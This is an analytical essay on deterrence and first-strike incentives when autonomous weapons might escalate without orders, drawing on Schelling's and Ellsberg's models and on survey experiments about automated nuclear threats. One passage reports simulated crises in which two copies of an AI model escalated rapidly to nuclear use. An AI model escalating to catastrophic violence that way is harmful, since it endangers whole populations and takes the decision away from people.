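# Would a Rival Strike First Against Autonomous Forces That Might Escalate on Their Own?

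## What it means to threaten with forces one does not fully control

Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by making the consequences look too harmful. Most deterrent threats depend on a decision someone would make, such as a president ordering a counterattack after an invasion. Autonomous forces are weapons and command systems that can select and carry out military actions without a further human order, for example armed drones that patrol a strait and fire on whatever their software classes as hostile. Such forces make another kind of threat possible, because a rival has good reason not to start a crisis in which those drones might open fire even though no leader wanted them to.

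The rival also has good reason to get rid of the drones, and their location, fuel supply and (usually) radio link give it something to attack. Fear of the drones may lead a government to give up its claim to a disputed island, or it may lead it to bomb the hangar instead. A state that makes its machines more alarming may therefore strengthen both the incentive to concede and the incentive to strike.

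### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

The idea of leaving a disaster partly to chance is much older than military AI. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) developed it for the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union, starting from a weakness in threats of mutual ruin. Suppose a state vows to start a nuclear war if its rival seizes a small island, and the rival seizes it. The state must now choose between losing only the island and losing its cities as well. Carrying out the threat can no longer prevent the seizure and would only be revenge. The rival can foresee this before it moves, so the vow does little to deter it.

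One way to make a threat credible is to remove the choice of whether to carry it out. Schelling described American troops in Europe as a trip wire, there to convince Moscow that a war in Europe would involve the United States whether Washington liked it or not. Saying "we might respond" usually doesn't make a threat credible, because it concedes that leaders will still be free to choose, and the rival can guess what they will choose. But Schelling thought such a threat could work if "the final decision is not altogether under the threatener's control." The uncertainty then comes from false alarms, panicking officers or faulty machinery, so a rival is still in danger even if it knows the threatener would rather avoid war.

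Some invented numbers help here. Say that all-out war would cost each side 100, and that the island is worth 8 to the state that holds it and 3 to the rival. To threaten certain war is to offer to pay 100 for something worth 8, which nobody believes. A one-in-twenty chance of war costs each side 5 on average. The holder can plausibly run that risk for a stake of 8, while the rival would be foolish to run it for a stake of 3. If the rival goes ahead anyway, the holder still has, as Schelling pointed out for the same odds, nineteen chances in twenty of escaping a general war. (The numbers are kind to the holder. Swap the 8 and the 3, and it is the holder who should back down.)

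Schelling also gives the example of two people in a boat. If one threatens to capsize it unless the other rows, the other can dismiss the threat. Rocking the boat is more persuasive, but only because it might really tip over. His purest example is a roulette wheel in a box. The wheel spins every day with a known probability of starting total war, and its owner cannot stop it until the rival meets the owner's demands. Schelling added in a footnote that this tactic may be less risky the more automatic the mechanism is, because the rival has less incentive to prolong the standoff to test the owner's nerve. That is about as close as his 1960 book comes to a case for autonomous forces.

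*Unordered escalation* is an attack or a widening of a conflict by a state's forces that its leaders did not order. For example, a patrol drone might sink a coastguard ship while the two governments are still talking. A *manufactured risk* is a chance of unordered escalation that a state deliberately creates or tolerates to frighten a rival, for instance by leaving that drone free to fire during a crisis and letting the rival find out. A software fault that the drone's owner doesn't know about is dangerous, but it isn't a manufactured risk. Schelling noticed, though, that such a danger can deter even when nobody planned it, and the rival will often be unable to tell whether the danger is deliberate.

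*Brinkmanship* is bargaining by raising a shared risk of disaster until one side gives way. One of Schelling's examples was an armoured column on its way to Berlin after the Soviets had closed the roads. The column might achieve little militarily, but it would create a situation that neither side could be sure of controlling. Schelling pictured the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper further down, rather than a cliff edge where one can stand firmly and decide whether to jump. A climber on the slope may slip despite every effort and drag along anyone on the same rope.

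A threat of this kind endangers the threatener as well as the rival. Schelling imagined a one per cent risk of disaster for every week in which the rival fails to comply. That comes to nearly 10 per cent over ten weeks and about 41 per cent over a year. Schelling thought that such a threat defeats itself if it is too large, because even a rival that gives in on the first day may not finish complying before disaster strikes. A month without disaster does not show that the risk was imaginary.

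### Striking because of tonight, or because of five years from now

A frightened state might launch either of two kinds of first strike. *Preemption* is striking first because one expects an attack very soon. For example, a government that sees enemy crews loading bombs and expects a raid at dawn might bomb the runway at midnight. A *preventive attack* is a strike to stop a danger that one expects later, when no attack seems imminent. The same government might bomb an aircraft factory because planes built there could threaten its cities in five years.

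Commentators often use "preemptive" and "preventive" interchangeably, but the motives differ. A government that attacks preemptively would prefer peace but believes it has already lost the chance of it, whereas one that attacks preventively gives up peace it could have now because it expects to be in a worse position later.

Autonomous forces make it harder to tell preemption from preventive attack. Leaders usually make some visible preparations before an attack they order, but a drone fleet with a small chance of firing on its own every day may give no such sign. The sensible test is how soon the striking state expects the attack. Hitting the fleet in the middle of a standoff, in the belief that the drones may fire within hours, is preemption. Hitting it in calm times, or before the drones leave the factory, is a preventive attack. The same labels apply whether or not a human would have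 given the order to fire, but reassurance is much harder when no one would have. A leader can calm the fear of an ordered attack by promising that none is coming, but cannot honestly promise much about an unordered one.

The temptation to strike first depends on the *first-strike advantage*, which is how much better a state fares in a war it starts than in one its rival starts. This advantage is large for two air forces that park their planes on open runways, since whichever attacks first can destroy the other's planes on the ground. *Second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after being attacked first, makes starting a war less attractive. The standard example is a missile submarine hidden at sea. If both states have such submarines, and neither would gain by striking first even in a crisis, they have *crisis stability*.

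The *critical risk* is the probability of being attacked above which striking first is better than waiting. Suppose a state loses nothing in peace, 60 in a war it starts, and 100 in a war the rival starts. Its expected loss from waiting is 100 times the probability of attack, so it does better to strike once that probability passes 60 per cent. If a new weapon cuts its losses in a war it starts to 20, the critical risk drops to 20 per cent, and the state now does better to strike at levels of risk it would previously have tolerated. In Schelling's model of surprise attack, each side's fear also increases the other's. A manufactured risk must therefore be large enough to frighten the rival without pushing the rival's estimate of the probability of attack above the rival's own critical risk.

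*Pre-delegation* means giving subordinates or machines authority to use force before a crisis reaches the point of use. For example, a navy might tell its submarine captains in peacetime that they may fire if war comes and they lose contact with the capital. *Decision time* is the time between a warning and the last moment when leaders can still choose a response. If radar picks up missiles at noon that will land at 12:20, and an order takes five minutes to reach the launchers, the decision time is fifteen minutes.

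### What militaries have in late 2026

International forums have no common definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress. The core of the US military's definition, in Directive 3000.09, is a weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator," as quoted in *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The definition depends on what the human does, not on how advanced the machinery is. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, distinguished these weapons from semi-autonomous ones, such as today's precision-guided munitions, and corrected a common belief that US policy requires a human in the loop. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," according to the Department of Defense's announcement of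 the 2023 version. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

Autonomous conventional weapons exist, and militaries have used some of them. Defensive ones are not new. The Department of Defense's original 2012 directive already let commanders use human-supervised autonomous weapons to protect crewed bases and vehicles against saturation attacks, so long as the targets were not people. It also required designers to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed craft would not pick new targets after losing its communications. A lost link is one of the likelier ways for escalation to begin without orders, so a state that follows this rule removes a risk that it would keep if it were deliberately creating risk to threaten a rival.

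The public evidence on offensive weapons is thinner. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but have not been widely deployed. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports concern about such weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. About 100 countries wanted binding rules at the UN talks, which ended on 21 November, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the delegates settled for two more years of discussion. Such autonomy can be quite limited, as with a Swedish drone described by Amir (2026) in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, which relied on a map that a human had drawn.

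The scale of autonomous forces is about to grow. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operation by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. However, the command's mission statement refers to "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and a person may still pilot an unmanned craft remotely.

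Unlike autonomous forces, AI decision-support systems leave the order to a person. They sort intelligence, assess threats or suggest plans, and they are in regular use. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran. Because a person still orders any attack that follows a system's bad advice, decision support does not by itself create a chance threat. It can still make a crisis worse. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for human judgment, and that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own.

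One fear is that AI could launch nuclear weapons automatically. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, find very little inclination anywhere to hand that decision to a machine, even though doing so could in principle strengthen deterrence by making retaliation more likely. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear use. However, the Arms Control Association points out that the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions or means of holding one another to such pledges.

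Nobody has announced anything like Schelling's box. The nearest real equivalent is conventional machines operating close to a rival's forces. Erskine and Miller give the example of autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles whose interactions lead to an escalation neither side intended. Schelling argued that any limited war between great powers raises the chance of a general one, and compared the process to a series of trip wires, each attached to its own chance mechanism. A clash between drones could be an early trip wire even if humans control every nuclear launch.

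### What the rival can do about it

In the story of the box, the rival can do little except comply or sit and listen to the wheel. A real rival has four options.

The rival can concede, as the threatener hopes, by dropping its claim or calling off its operation, and the tension that made the machines dangerous then subsides. Or it can wait, keeping its position and accepting some risk each day in the hope that the other side will back down first or that the machines are safer than they look.

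The rival can also strike the autonomous forces or disable them early, with missiles, jamming or a cyberattack, either preemptively in the crisis or preventively beforehand. Schelling saw this danger in ordinary deterrence. A threat of destruction works only if it implies a promise that those who comply will be safe, and a state with too great a capacity for surprise attack may provoke the strike it fears. Deliberately creating a risk that forces will attack without orders weakens that promise, because they might attack a rival that has complied.

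The rival can also pre-delegate, giving commanders in the field the authority to launch so that an attack on its leaders' communications cannot prevent retaliation. The *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable on emerging technologies and strategic stability lists this among the likely reactions of a state that fears for its nuclear forces. The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, a partly automatic system for sending launch orders after a strike had killed the leadership. A rival that pre-delegates adds a second source of escalation that leaders do not fully control, alongside the autonomous forces.

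A government can combine these responses, for instance by waiting in public while it quietly loosens its commanders' instructions. A state that is thinking of manufacturing a risk needs to know which of the four responses the risk would make more likely than if its rival faced ordinary forces that fire only on orders.

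## How much automated threats add to deterrence

A state that deliberately creates a risk hopes its rival will concede. There is no historical data on whether people back down more readily when a machine will carry out a nuclear threat. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz therefore tested this on British citizens and members of parliament, using a hypothetical war (*Delegating Destruction*, 2026).

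The argument starts from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other must swerve or crash. Bargaining theorists call this tying one's hands. Leaders can do it by making a public threat they would be embarrassed to drop, putting missiles on hair-trigger alert, or giving officers authority to launch. But in each case a person still decides whether to fire, and that person may realize that firing is suicidal. A launch computer fires when its conditions are met, however ruinous the result, unless its programmers built in a test of the consequences.

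Schwartz and Horowitz claim that less human control makes a threat more believable, and that a more believable threat makes the target more willing to back down. They don't claim that automation removes people altogether. Somebody still has to design the system and switch it on, and somebody may be able to override it.

Schelling's roulette wheel might start a war on any day until the rival complies. Their machine is more like a trip wire, because it is supposed to fire only if the rival crosses a stated line. It also creates a chance of escalation that nobody ordered, but only because it might malfunction and fire when nobody has crossed the line.

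### An invasion of Estonia, with and without a launch computer

In all three experiments, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, and Vladimir Putin is still in power. He publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

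For the first study, Schwartz and Horowitz recruited 800 British citizens in September 2023 and gave each one of two versions of this threat. In one, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if they detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both versions stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, a measure of the threat's credibility. They also reported how strongly they supported or opposed Britain joining NATO in crossing it, a measure of whether the threat works.

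Automation raised respondents' average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. It also raised the share who strongly opposed crossing the line, from 10.9 per cent when Putin would decide to 20 per cent under the automated threat. Overall support for crossing changed less, staying between 42 and 47 per cent, so some of the new strong opponents must have come from people who were already mildly opposed or undecided.

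Respondents also estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line. Their estimates were more than 13 points higher under automation. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to increase support for military spending and reduce support for nuclear disarmament, but they found no significant difference. They suggest that any nuclear threat alarms people so much that the launch computer can add little to their alarm.

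The wording of the first study was rather strong, since a real system might well have an override. So in February 2024 the researchers ran it again on about 1,060 citizens, leaving out the sentences on whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible and an accident more likely. The effect on willingness to back down was in the same direction as before but no longer statistically significant. The estimate was imprecise, so the effect may still exist, but the evidence that automated threats make the public more willing to back down comes mainly from the version that spelled out the loss of human control.

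The third study, in October 2024, used the softer wording on 117 MPs. With so few people, the researchers showed every MP both versions, in random order. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier draft of the same research, also gave the MPs' answers to a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons:

| MPs' average answers | Vague warning | Explicit nuclear threat, not automated | Explicit nuclear threat, automated |
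|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | no figure | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated, or roughly ten people out of 117. If automation had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in fifty. This is fairly good evidence, but the researchers tested three outcomes and only this one showed a significant difference. The MPs rated the automated and non-automated threats equally credible, at about 39 per cent, and automation did not significantly raise their estimate of the risk of an accident.

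Much of an automated threat's effect may come from its being explicit. On the seven-point scale, moving from the vague warning to an ordinary nuclear threat shifted the MPs by 0.39 points, and automating the threat added only 0.18. The share of MPs who would support crossing the line was 13.3 percentage points lower under the explicit automated threat than under the vague warning, and automation accounts for about 9 of those points. Automation therefore accounts for about a third of the total effect on the first measure and about two-thirds on the second. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), an article for a general audience, calls the effects of automation "meaningful but modest", which seems right.

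### Why MPs backed away from a threat they found no more credible

One of Schwartz and Horowitz's two explanations for the MPs' odd combination of answers is that their best guess was the same in both cases, but they were less sure of it when a computer was in charge, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer as they might with Putin. Given that uncertainty, some MPs may have preferred the limited loss of backing down to the risk of nuclear war.

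In a plain calculation of expected loss, this extra doubt shouldn't matter, because a firm estimate of 39 per cent gives the same result as an uncertain one that is equally likely to be 10 or 68 per cent. The explanation therefore works only if MPs disliked unknown odds more than known ones, as many people do, or thought that an automated launch would be harder to limit to one weapon.

The other explanation is political cover. An MP who wants to stay out of the war may find it easier to justify that to voters by pointing to an unprecedented launch computer than to one more threat from Putin. This assumes that politicians care about public opinion on nuclear matters, for which there is some evidence. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and on British and American government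 employees. Public support made these policymakers more willing to endorse the first use of nuclear weapons against countries that have none. That is also a reason to take the two public samples seriously, even though the public doesn't command military forces.

No direct evidence supports either explanation, and they have different implications for a state considering deliberately creating a risk. If the MPs wanted an excuse to concede, automation made conceding easier without making an attack look more likely, so it gave them no new reason to strike first. If they were unsure what the computer would do, that unease might also make them want to get rid of the computer.

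### Nobody asked about attacking the computer

The most important limit of these experiments is that respondents were not asked whether NATO should bomb the launch system, jam its sensors or break into its software. They could support or oppose using missiles and strike aircraft to defend Estonia, and the first study also included a question about other military action to help the Estonians. A respondent who wanted to disable the computer before sending the aircraft could not say so, and might have been counted among those who opposed crossing the line.

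The experiments therefore measure willingness to concede but not willingness to strike first. Support for crossing the line fell by 9 points, but support for striking the system could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. Weighing those 9 points against the harm of a war leaves out any change in the rival's willingness to strike first.

Even with the missing question added, the Estonian scenario would be a poor test of preemption against conventional forces. NATO missiles and strike aircraft trigger the launch, so an air raid on the system could set it off. Russia also has a nuclear arsenal too large for any single raid to destroy. A rival facing a few dozen armed drones at a forward base has a much easier target and much less to fear if some survive. Schwartz and Horowitz leave it to future research whether their results apply to conventional threats.

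The scenario also favored the government making the threat by removing any doubt that the system existed. A real government would have to convince its rival, and it probably wouldn't share the source code, which might reveal a weakness. If automation brings leverage, governments also have a motive to lie about having it. Schwartz and Horowitz think that a test, a public announcement or intercepted messages could help convince a rival, and that the claim would be more believable if it came from an autocrat who distrusts the army or a state that is losing a war.

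They add that a rival might be deterred without being certain the system is real, as long as there is a reasonable chance that it is. That is plausible, but the experiments did not vary how likely the system was to be real. As a rough estimate, if a rival sees a 50% chance that the system is real, the 12.3-point gain in credibility from the first study would shrink to about 6 points.

### People usually still have a choice

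Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), object to the idea that brinkmanship works by taking the decision away from leaders. An accident can make a crisis worse, but a nuclear war still requires a leader to choose to respond with nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Leaders on both sides still had to decide how to respond, and they chose not to go to war.

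Pauly and McDermott replace Schelling's slope with a cliff that has ledges. A climber who falls will probably land on one, perhaps injured, and can then choose to climb back up or go further down.

Pauly and McDermott argue that a rival can fear a nuclear threat even if leaders keep that choice and nuclear war would be suicidal. Leaders panic, misread their enemies and want revenge, so a rival can't be sure they will stop escalating. A threat can therefore leave something to chance even when a person fully controls the weapons. On this view, a launch computer adds less than one might expect, because the ordinary threat is already unpredictable. The MPs' answers fit this view well, since they put the chance of nuclear use at nearly 39 per cent with no automation involved.

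Pauly and McDermott make one exception, for "a preexisting doomsday machine". Schwartz and Horowitz reply that they are studying exactly this exception.

The reply works for a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but few systems come close to that. Even the Soviet Perimeter system left the launch to an officer in a bunker. The objection is stronger against conventional autonomous forces. A patrol drone can sink a ship without orders, but the other side's leaders still decide whether to retaliate, unless they have automated their response too.

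However, people who can override an automated system may not do so. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) recounts how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but decided to trust it. A leader with a few minutes to cancel a launch might do the same, which would in effect make the launch automatic.

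Pauly and McDermott also explain that a threat can fail because it is too frightening. During the Vietnam War, Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that anger might drive him to do anything, and he sent nuclear-armed bombers towards Soviet airspace to support the act. North Vietnam's leaders saw a calculating politician who was withdrawing his troops. But the threat might have failed even if they had believed it, because a target has little reason to give in to a madman who may attack anyway.

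Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents may help the threatener, because it adds to the danger that the target wants to escape. But the accident question in the first study was about a mistaken launch when NATO had *not* crossed the line. People who thought such a launch was likely believed that obeying Putin might not save them. Their fear is as good a reason to disable the system as to concede, unless they also expect Russia to switch it off once the crisis is over.

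### Cheap weapons and tied hands

An older argument seems to suggest that autonomous weapons hardly matter between equals. *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) starts from the standard view that a threat is credible when the state making it would gain by carrying it out, or has accepted a loss that a bluffer would refuse. A state is willing to fight if *pv* − *c* is greater than zero, where *p* is its chance of winning, *v* is the value of what it would win, and *c* is the losses it would suffer from the war.

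Autonomous weapons reduce *c* by keeping soldiers away from the fighting. Say that a state has an even chance of winning something worth 40, so that it expects to gain 20. Against a weak opponent its only cost is that of sending its own forces. If drones cut that from 30 to 10, a threat that used to be a bluff becomes real. Now give the opponent missiles that would do another 70 of damage at home. The drones cut the total cost from 100 to 80, and the state still has no wish to fight. (For simplicity, the chance of winning is the same in both cases.)

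Sterbenz and Trager conclude that autonomous weapons will make strong states' threats against weak ones more credible, but will change little between states that can badly hurt each other. Moving cheap drones to the border doesn't show that a government would accept the destruction of its cities. To show that, it still has to risk something it values, such as the lives of its own soldiers. They expect the willingness to risk lives to become a stronger signal as machines make it less necessary. Drones posted at a border would therefore be a poor substitute for the American troops Schelling described as a trip wire.

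All of this concerns what it costs a government to *choose* to fight. Sterbenz and Trager's evidence for low costs includes the 568 American drone strikes between 2002 and 2015, in which remote operators flew the drones and no pilot died. With a manufactured risk, a machine may start the fighting whatever its government wants, so the rival has to worry about it even when *pv* − *c* is far below zero, however little the machine costs. Sterbenz and Trager's conclusion about equals therefore doesn't contradict Schwartz and Horowitz. Sterbenz and Trager recognise that fast systems might interact in unforeseen ways or make a first strike more attractive, but they leave those dangers to future research.

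Tying defenders' hands, so that they must fight if challenged, can lead to more wars even when it deters some challengers. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) models a defender that may or may not care enough to fight and a challenger that may or may not be possible to deter. Suppose half of all defenders would fight and nothing will deter one challenger in ten. If defenders keep their freedom to choose, and challengers can tell which would fight, war breaks out only when an undeterrable challenger meets a determined defender, which is one encounter in twenty. If every defender binds itself to fight, war breaks out in one encounter in ten, but the challengers that can be deterred now leave the weak-willed defenders alone too.

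The commitments in this model are political, such as a public promise that would be damaging to break, but Sawada and colleagues cite Schwartz and Horowitz's work as evidence that people see automated systems as commitments too. Rivals that believe each other's threats may still escalate. In the simulated crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), two copies of one AI model judged each other highly credible and still escalated quickly to nuclear use.

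Sawada and colleagues suggest a less dangerous form of automation, in which a government has an algorithm assess its resolve and then takes visible, costly steps according to a rule fixed in advance. For example, it could issue warnings that set off expensive preparations, or use up ammunition where it harms nobody. Leaders would still decide whether to fight. In the model, this lowers the defender's signalling costs, and war is no more likely than with ordinary costly signals. But the rule also reveals when a defender would not fight, so it can't protect a bluffing government the way a launch computer might.

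## When fear of an unordered attack makes striking first rational

The Estonian experiments measured how many people would back away from a launch computer, but not when it would make sense to attack one. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked the more general question of when two governments that both prefer peace would attack each other out of fear. The paper, which later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same.

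By late 1957 the United States was placing up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) recounts that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned in April 1958 that bombers launched in response to a false radar signal could start a war.

### A game in which someone may attack by mistake

Two players each choose whether to attack. Peace is worth 1 to each of them. A player that attacks while the other holds back gets *h*, and the victim gets −*h*. If both attack at once, each gets 0. As long as *h* is below 1, even a successful surprise attack is worse than peace. (The first-strike advantage is therefore 2*h*.)

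So far neither player has a good reason to attack. Schelling then gave each player a probability *P* of attacking even after deciding not to, and assumed that both players know both values of *P*. He left the cause open. A player might be irrational or secretly prefer war, or it might be that "somebody will make a mistake and inadvertently send off the attacking force." That last possibility is unordered escalation, and a state that deliberately creates a risk of it is raising its own *P*.

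Take the decision of a rival that faces such a state, and write *P* for the threatener's probability. If the rival attacks, it gets *h* when the threatener's forces would have stayed put and 0 when they attack as well, which averages *h*(1 − *P*). If it waits, it gets 1 when nothing happens and −*h* when the threatener's forces attack, which averages (1 − *P*) − *hP*. Waiting is therefore better when

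(1 − *P*) − *hP* > *h*(1 − *P*).

The *hP* terms cancel, leaving *P* < 1 − *h*. The rival's own forces might also attack by mistake, but this doesn't affect its choice, because a mistaken attack has the same result as an ordered one.

Schelling set *h* at 0.5, so the threshold is also 0.5. When both players have a *P* of 0.2, waiting is worth 0.64 to each if the other also decides to wait, and attacking is worth 0.4, so both wait. (These figures allow for each player's own mistakes.) When both have a *P* of 0.8, waiting is worth only 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack and end up with 0. A binding agreement to wait would have been worth 0.04 to each.

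The payoffs don't have to be so symmetrical. In general, waiting is better as long as

*P* / (1 − *P*) < (cost of attacking wrongly) / (cost of wrongly failing to attack).

The left side is the odds that the threatener's forces will attack. In Schelling's example, a rival that wrongly attacks starts a war when those forces would have stayed put, and loses 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. A rival that wrongly fails to attack is caught unprepared when it could have fought on equal terms, and also loses 0.5. The ratio of these losses is 1, so the rival should wait unless an attack is more likely than not. At a *P* of 0.2 the odds are 0.25, and at 0.8 they are 4.

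Now suppose that all the threatener's drones are in one hangar, so a successful raid is worth 0.9 to the rival. The rival then loses only 0.1 by attacking wrongly. The ratio falls to 0.2, and the rival should strike once *P* passes one in six, although the drones are no more dangerous than before. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) allows for such cases in a modern version of the game that sets the attacker's payoff and the victim's loss separately. The dangerous player in that version is a "bad type" that always attacks, so a player that sees its opponent hold back knows that the opponent is harmless. A day without an attack from a drone fleet is much less reassuring, because the same drones may malfunction the next day.

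### No change, and then war

In Schelling's most relevant example, *P* is the chance that a player attacks even if it decides to wait. One player is dangerous, with a *P* of 0.8, and the other is fairly safe, with a *P* of 0.2. If the safer player chose to wait, the dangerous one would prefer to wait too, since it would get 0.46 from waiting and 0.4 from attacking. But the safer player gets −0.14 from waiting and 0.1 from attacking, so it attacks. The dangerous player foresees this and attacks too, and both get 0. A government that meant only to frighten its rival with the risk of an unordered attack would therefore end up ordering one itself.

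If both values of *P* are below the threshold, each player can see that the other has no reason to strike, so the only thing left to fear is the accident itself. If either value is above it, that alone is reason enough to attack, and further layers of suspicion add nothing. Schelling had expected fear to build gradually, with a small chance of an accident making the rival a little more likely to attack, which would make the threatener more nervous, and so on until a small fear became a large one. According to Wilson, the all-or-nothing result disappointed Schelling, who moved on to a second model in which nervousness does build up.

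It should worry a state that manufactures risk. The table uses Schelling's payoffs, holds the rival's own *P* at 0.2 and raises the threatener's:

| Threatener's *P* | Rival's payoff from waiting | Rival's payoff from attacking | What the threatener ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
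| 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.10 | 0 |

As *P* rises, the rival's position gets steadily worse, but its decision stays the same until *P* passes 0.5. A threatener that watches only the rival's actions will see no difference between a *P* of 0 and a *P* of 0.48. A small further increase past 0.5 then changes the rival's decision, and the threatener loses everything.

The threatener is unlikely to know where the threshold is, because it depends on how well the rival thinks a raid would go. Suppose the threatener believes the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and raises *P* from 0.3 in steps of 0.1. The first step has a 25 per cent chance of starting a war. If each step passes without war, the chance rises to 33 per cent at the second, 50 per cent at the third and 100 per cent at the fourth. Each uneventful step narrows the range in which the threshold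 could lie, so the next step is more likely to cross it, even though the threatener may feel that its policy is working.

The threshold also applies to the total risk over a whole standoff. Schelling tried a version in which the players take turns and each turn carries its own chance of a mistaken attack. A one per cent daily risk adds up to just over 50 per cent after 69 days. If both sides expect the standoff to last that long, a rival with a threshold of 0.5 attacks on its first turn because it can see that the total risk is too high. A threatener that keeps the daily risk constant can therefore provoke an attack merely by convincing the rival that it is prepared to hold out for a long time.

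### The advantage of being bad at surprise attacks

In a footnote, Schelling considered a threatener with a *P* of 0.6 and a rival with a *P* of 0.2. Waiting is worth 0.12 to the rival and attacking is worth 0.2, so the rival attacks, the threatener does the same, and both get 0. If the rival's bombers are so slow and noisy that the threatener always sees them coming, a raid is worth 0 to the rival instead of 0.5. The value of waiting falls to 0.08, because the rival's accidental attacks no longer surprise the threatener, but waiting is now better than attacking. The threatener knows this and has no reason to attack either, so the rival gets 0.08 instead of 0 because its bombers are worse.

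With *h* at 0.5, this trick works only when the threatener's *P* is between 0.5 and about 0.67. Below that range, the rival would have waited anyway. Above it, an attack is so likely that the rival would rather fight without surprise than risk being caught unprepared. The threatener must also be able to see the handicap, because if it still fears a surprise raid, it will still be tempted to attack first.

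Schelling also analyzed surprise attacks that catch the other side unprepared only some of the time. If both sides have the same probability *Q* of succeeding, and a failed attempt is worth 0, the threshold becomes 1 − *Qh*. When *h* is 0.5, reducing *Q* from 1 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75. A lower *Q* can keep the peace even between governments that would prefer a successful surprise attack to peace. If *h* is 1.5, each would attack if success were certain, but when *Q* is 0.5 the threshold is 0.25, and both will wait if *P* is below that.

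Schelling compared the two sides to business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on their vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. By the same logic, a rival might gain from helping the threatener detect the rival's own bombers. The threatener can also disperse its drones or put them in hardened shelters, which makes the rival less confident that a raid would succeed.

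### Ellsberg's critical risk

The term "critical risk" comes from Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*. Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, was trying to work out how various American weapons would affect the Soviet temptation to strike. He calculated the critical risk as

(payoff from no war − payoff from striking first) / (payoff from no war − payoff from being struck first).

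One of Ellsberg's examples was a proposal to put medium-range missiles in Europe, at fixed sites that were easy to hit and slow to fire. Some invented numbers illustrate his concern. Suppose that the Soviet Union loses nothing if there is no war, 50 in a war it starts and 100 in a war the United States starts. Its critical risk is 50 per cent. The new missiles would do a lot of damage if the Americans fired first, but few would survive a Soviet attack. They might therefore raise the Soviet loss to 130 in a war the Americans start, but only to 52 in a war the Soviets start. The critical risk would then fall to 40 per cent, so less fear of an American attack would be enough to make a Soviet strike worthwhile, even though the Soviets would lose slightly more by striking first than before, which might look like better deterrence.

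Armed drones at a forward base could have the same effect, since they are dangerous in the air but vulnerable on the ground. Missile submarines have the opposite effect. They raise the rival's critical risk because they make striking first worse for the rival without adding much to what their owner could achieve by striking first.

With Schelling's payoffs of 1, 0.5 and −0.5, Ellsberg's formula gives a threshold of one third, compared with Schelling's one half. Ellsberg assumes that a state that strikes always attacks first, so it receives 0.5 even if the other side was going to attack anyway. In Schelling's calculation, the two attacks collide and both sides get 0, which makes striking less attractive. Ellsberg's threshold fits better if a rival could destroy the drones well before any malfunction, and Schelling's fits better if the drones may already be on their way.

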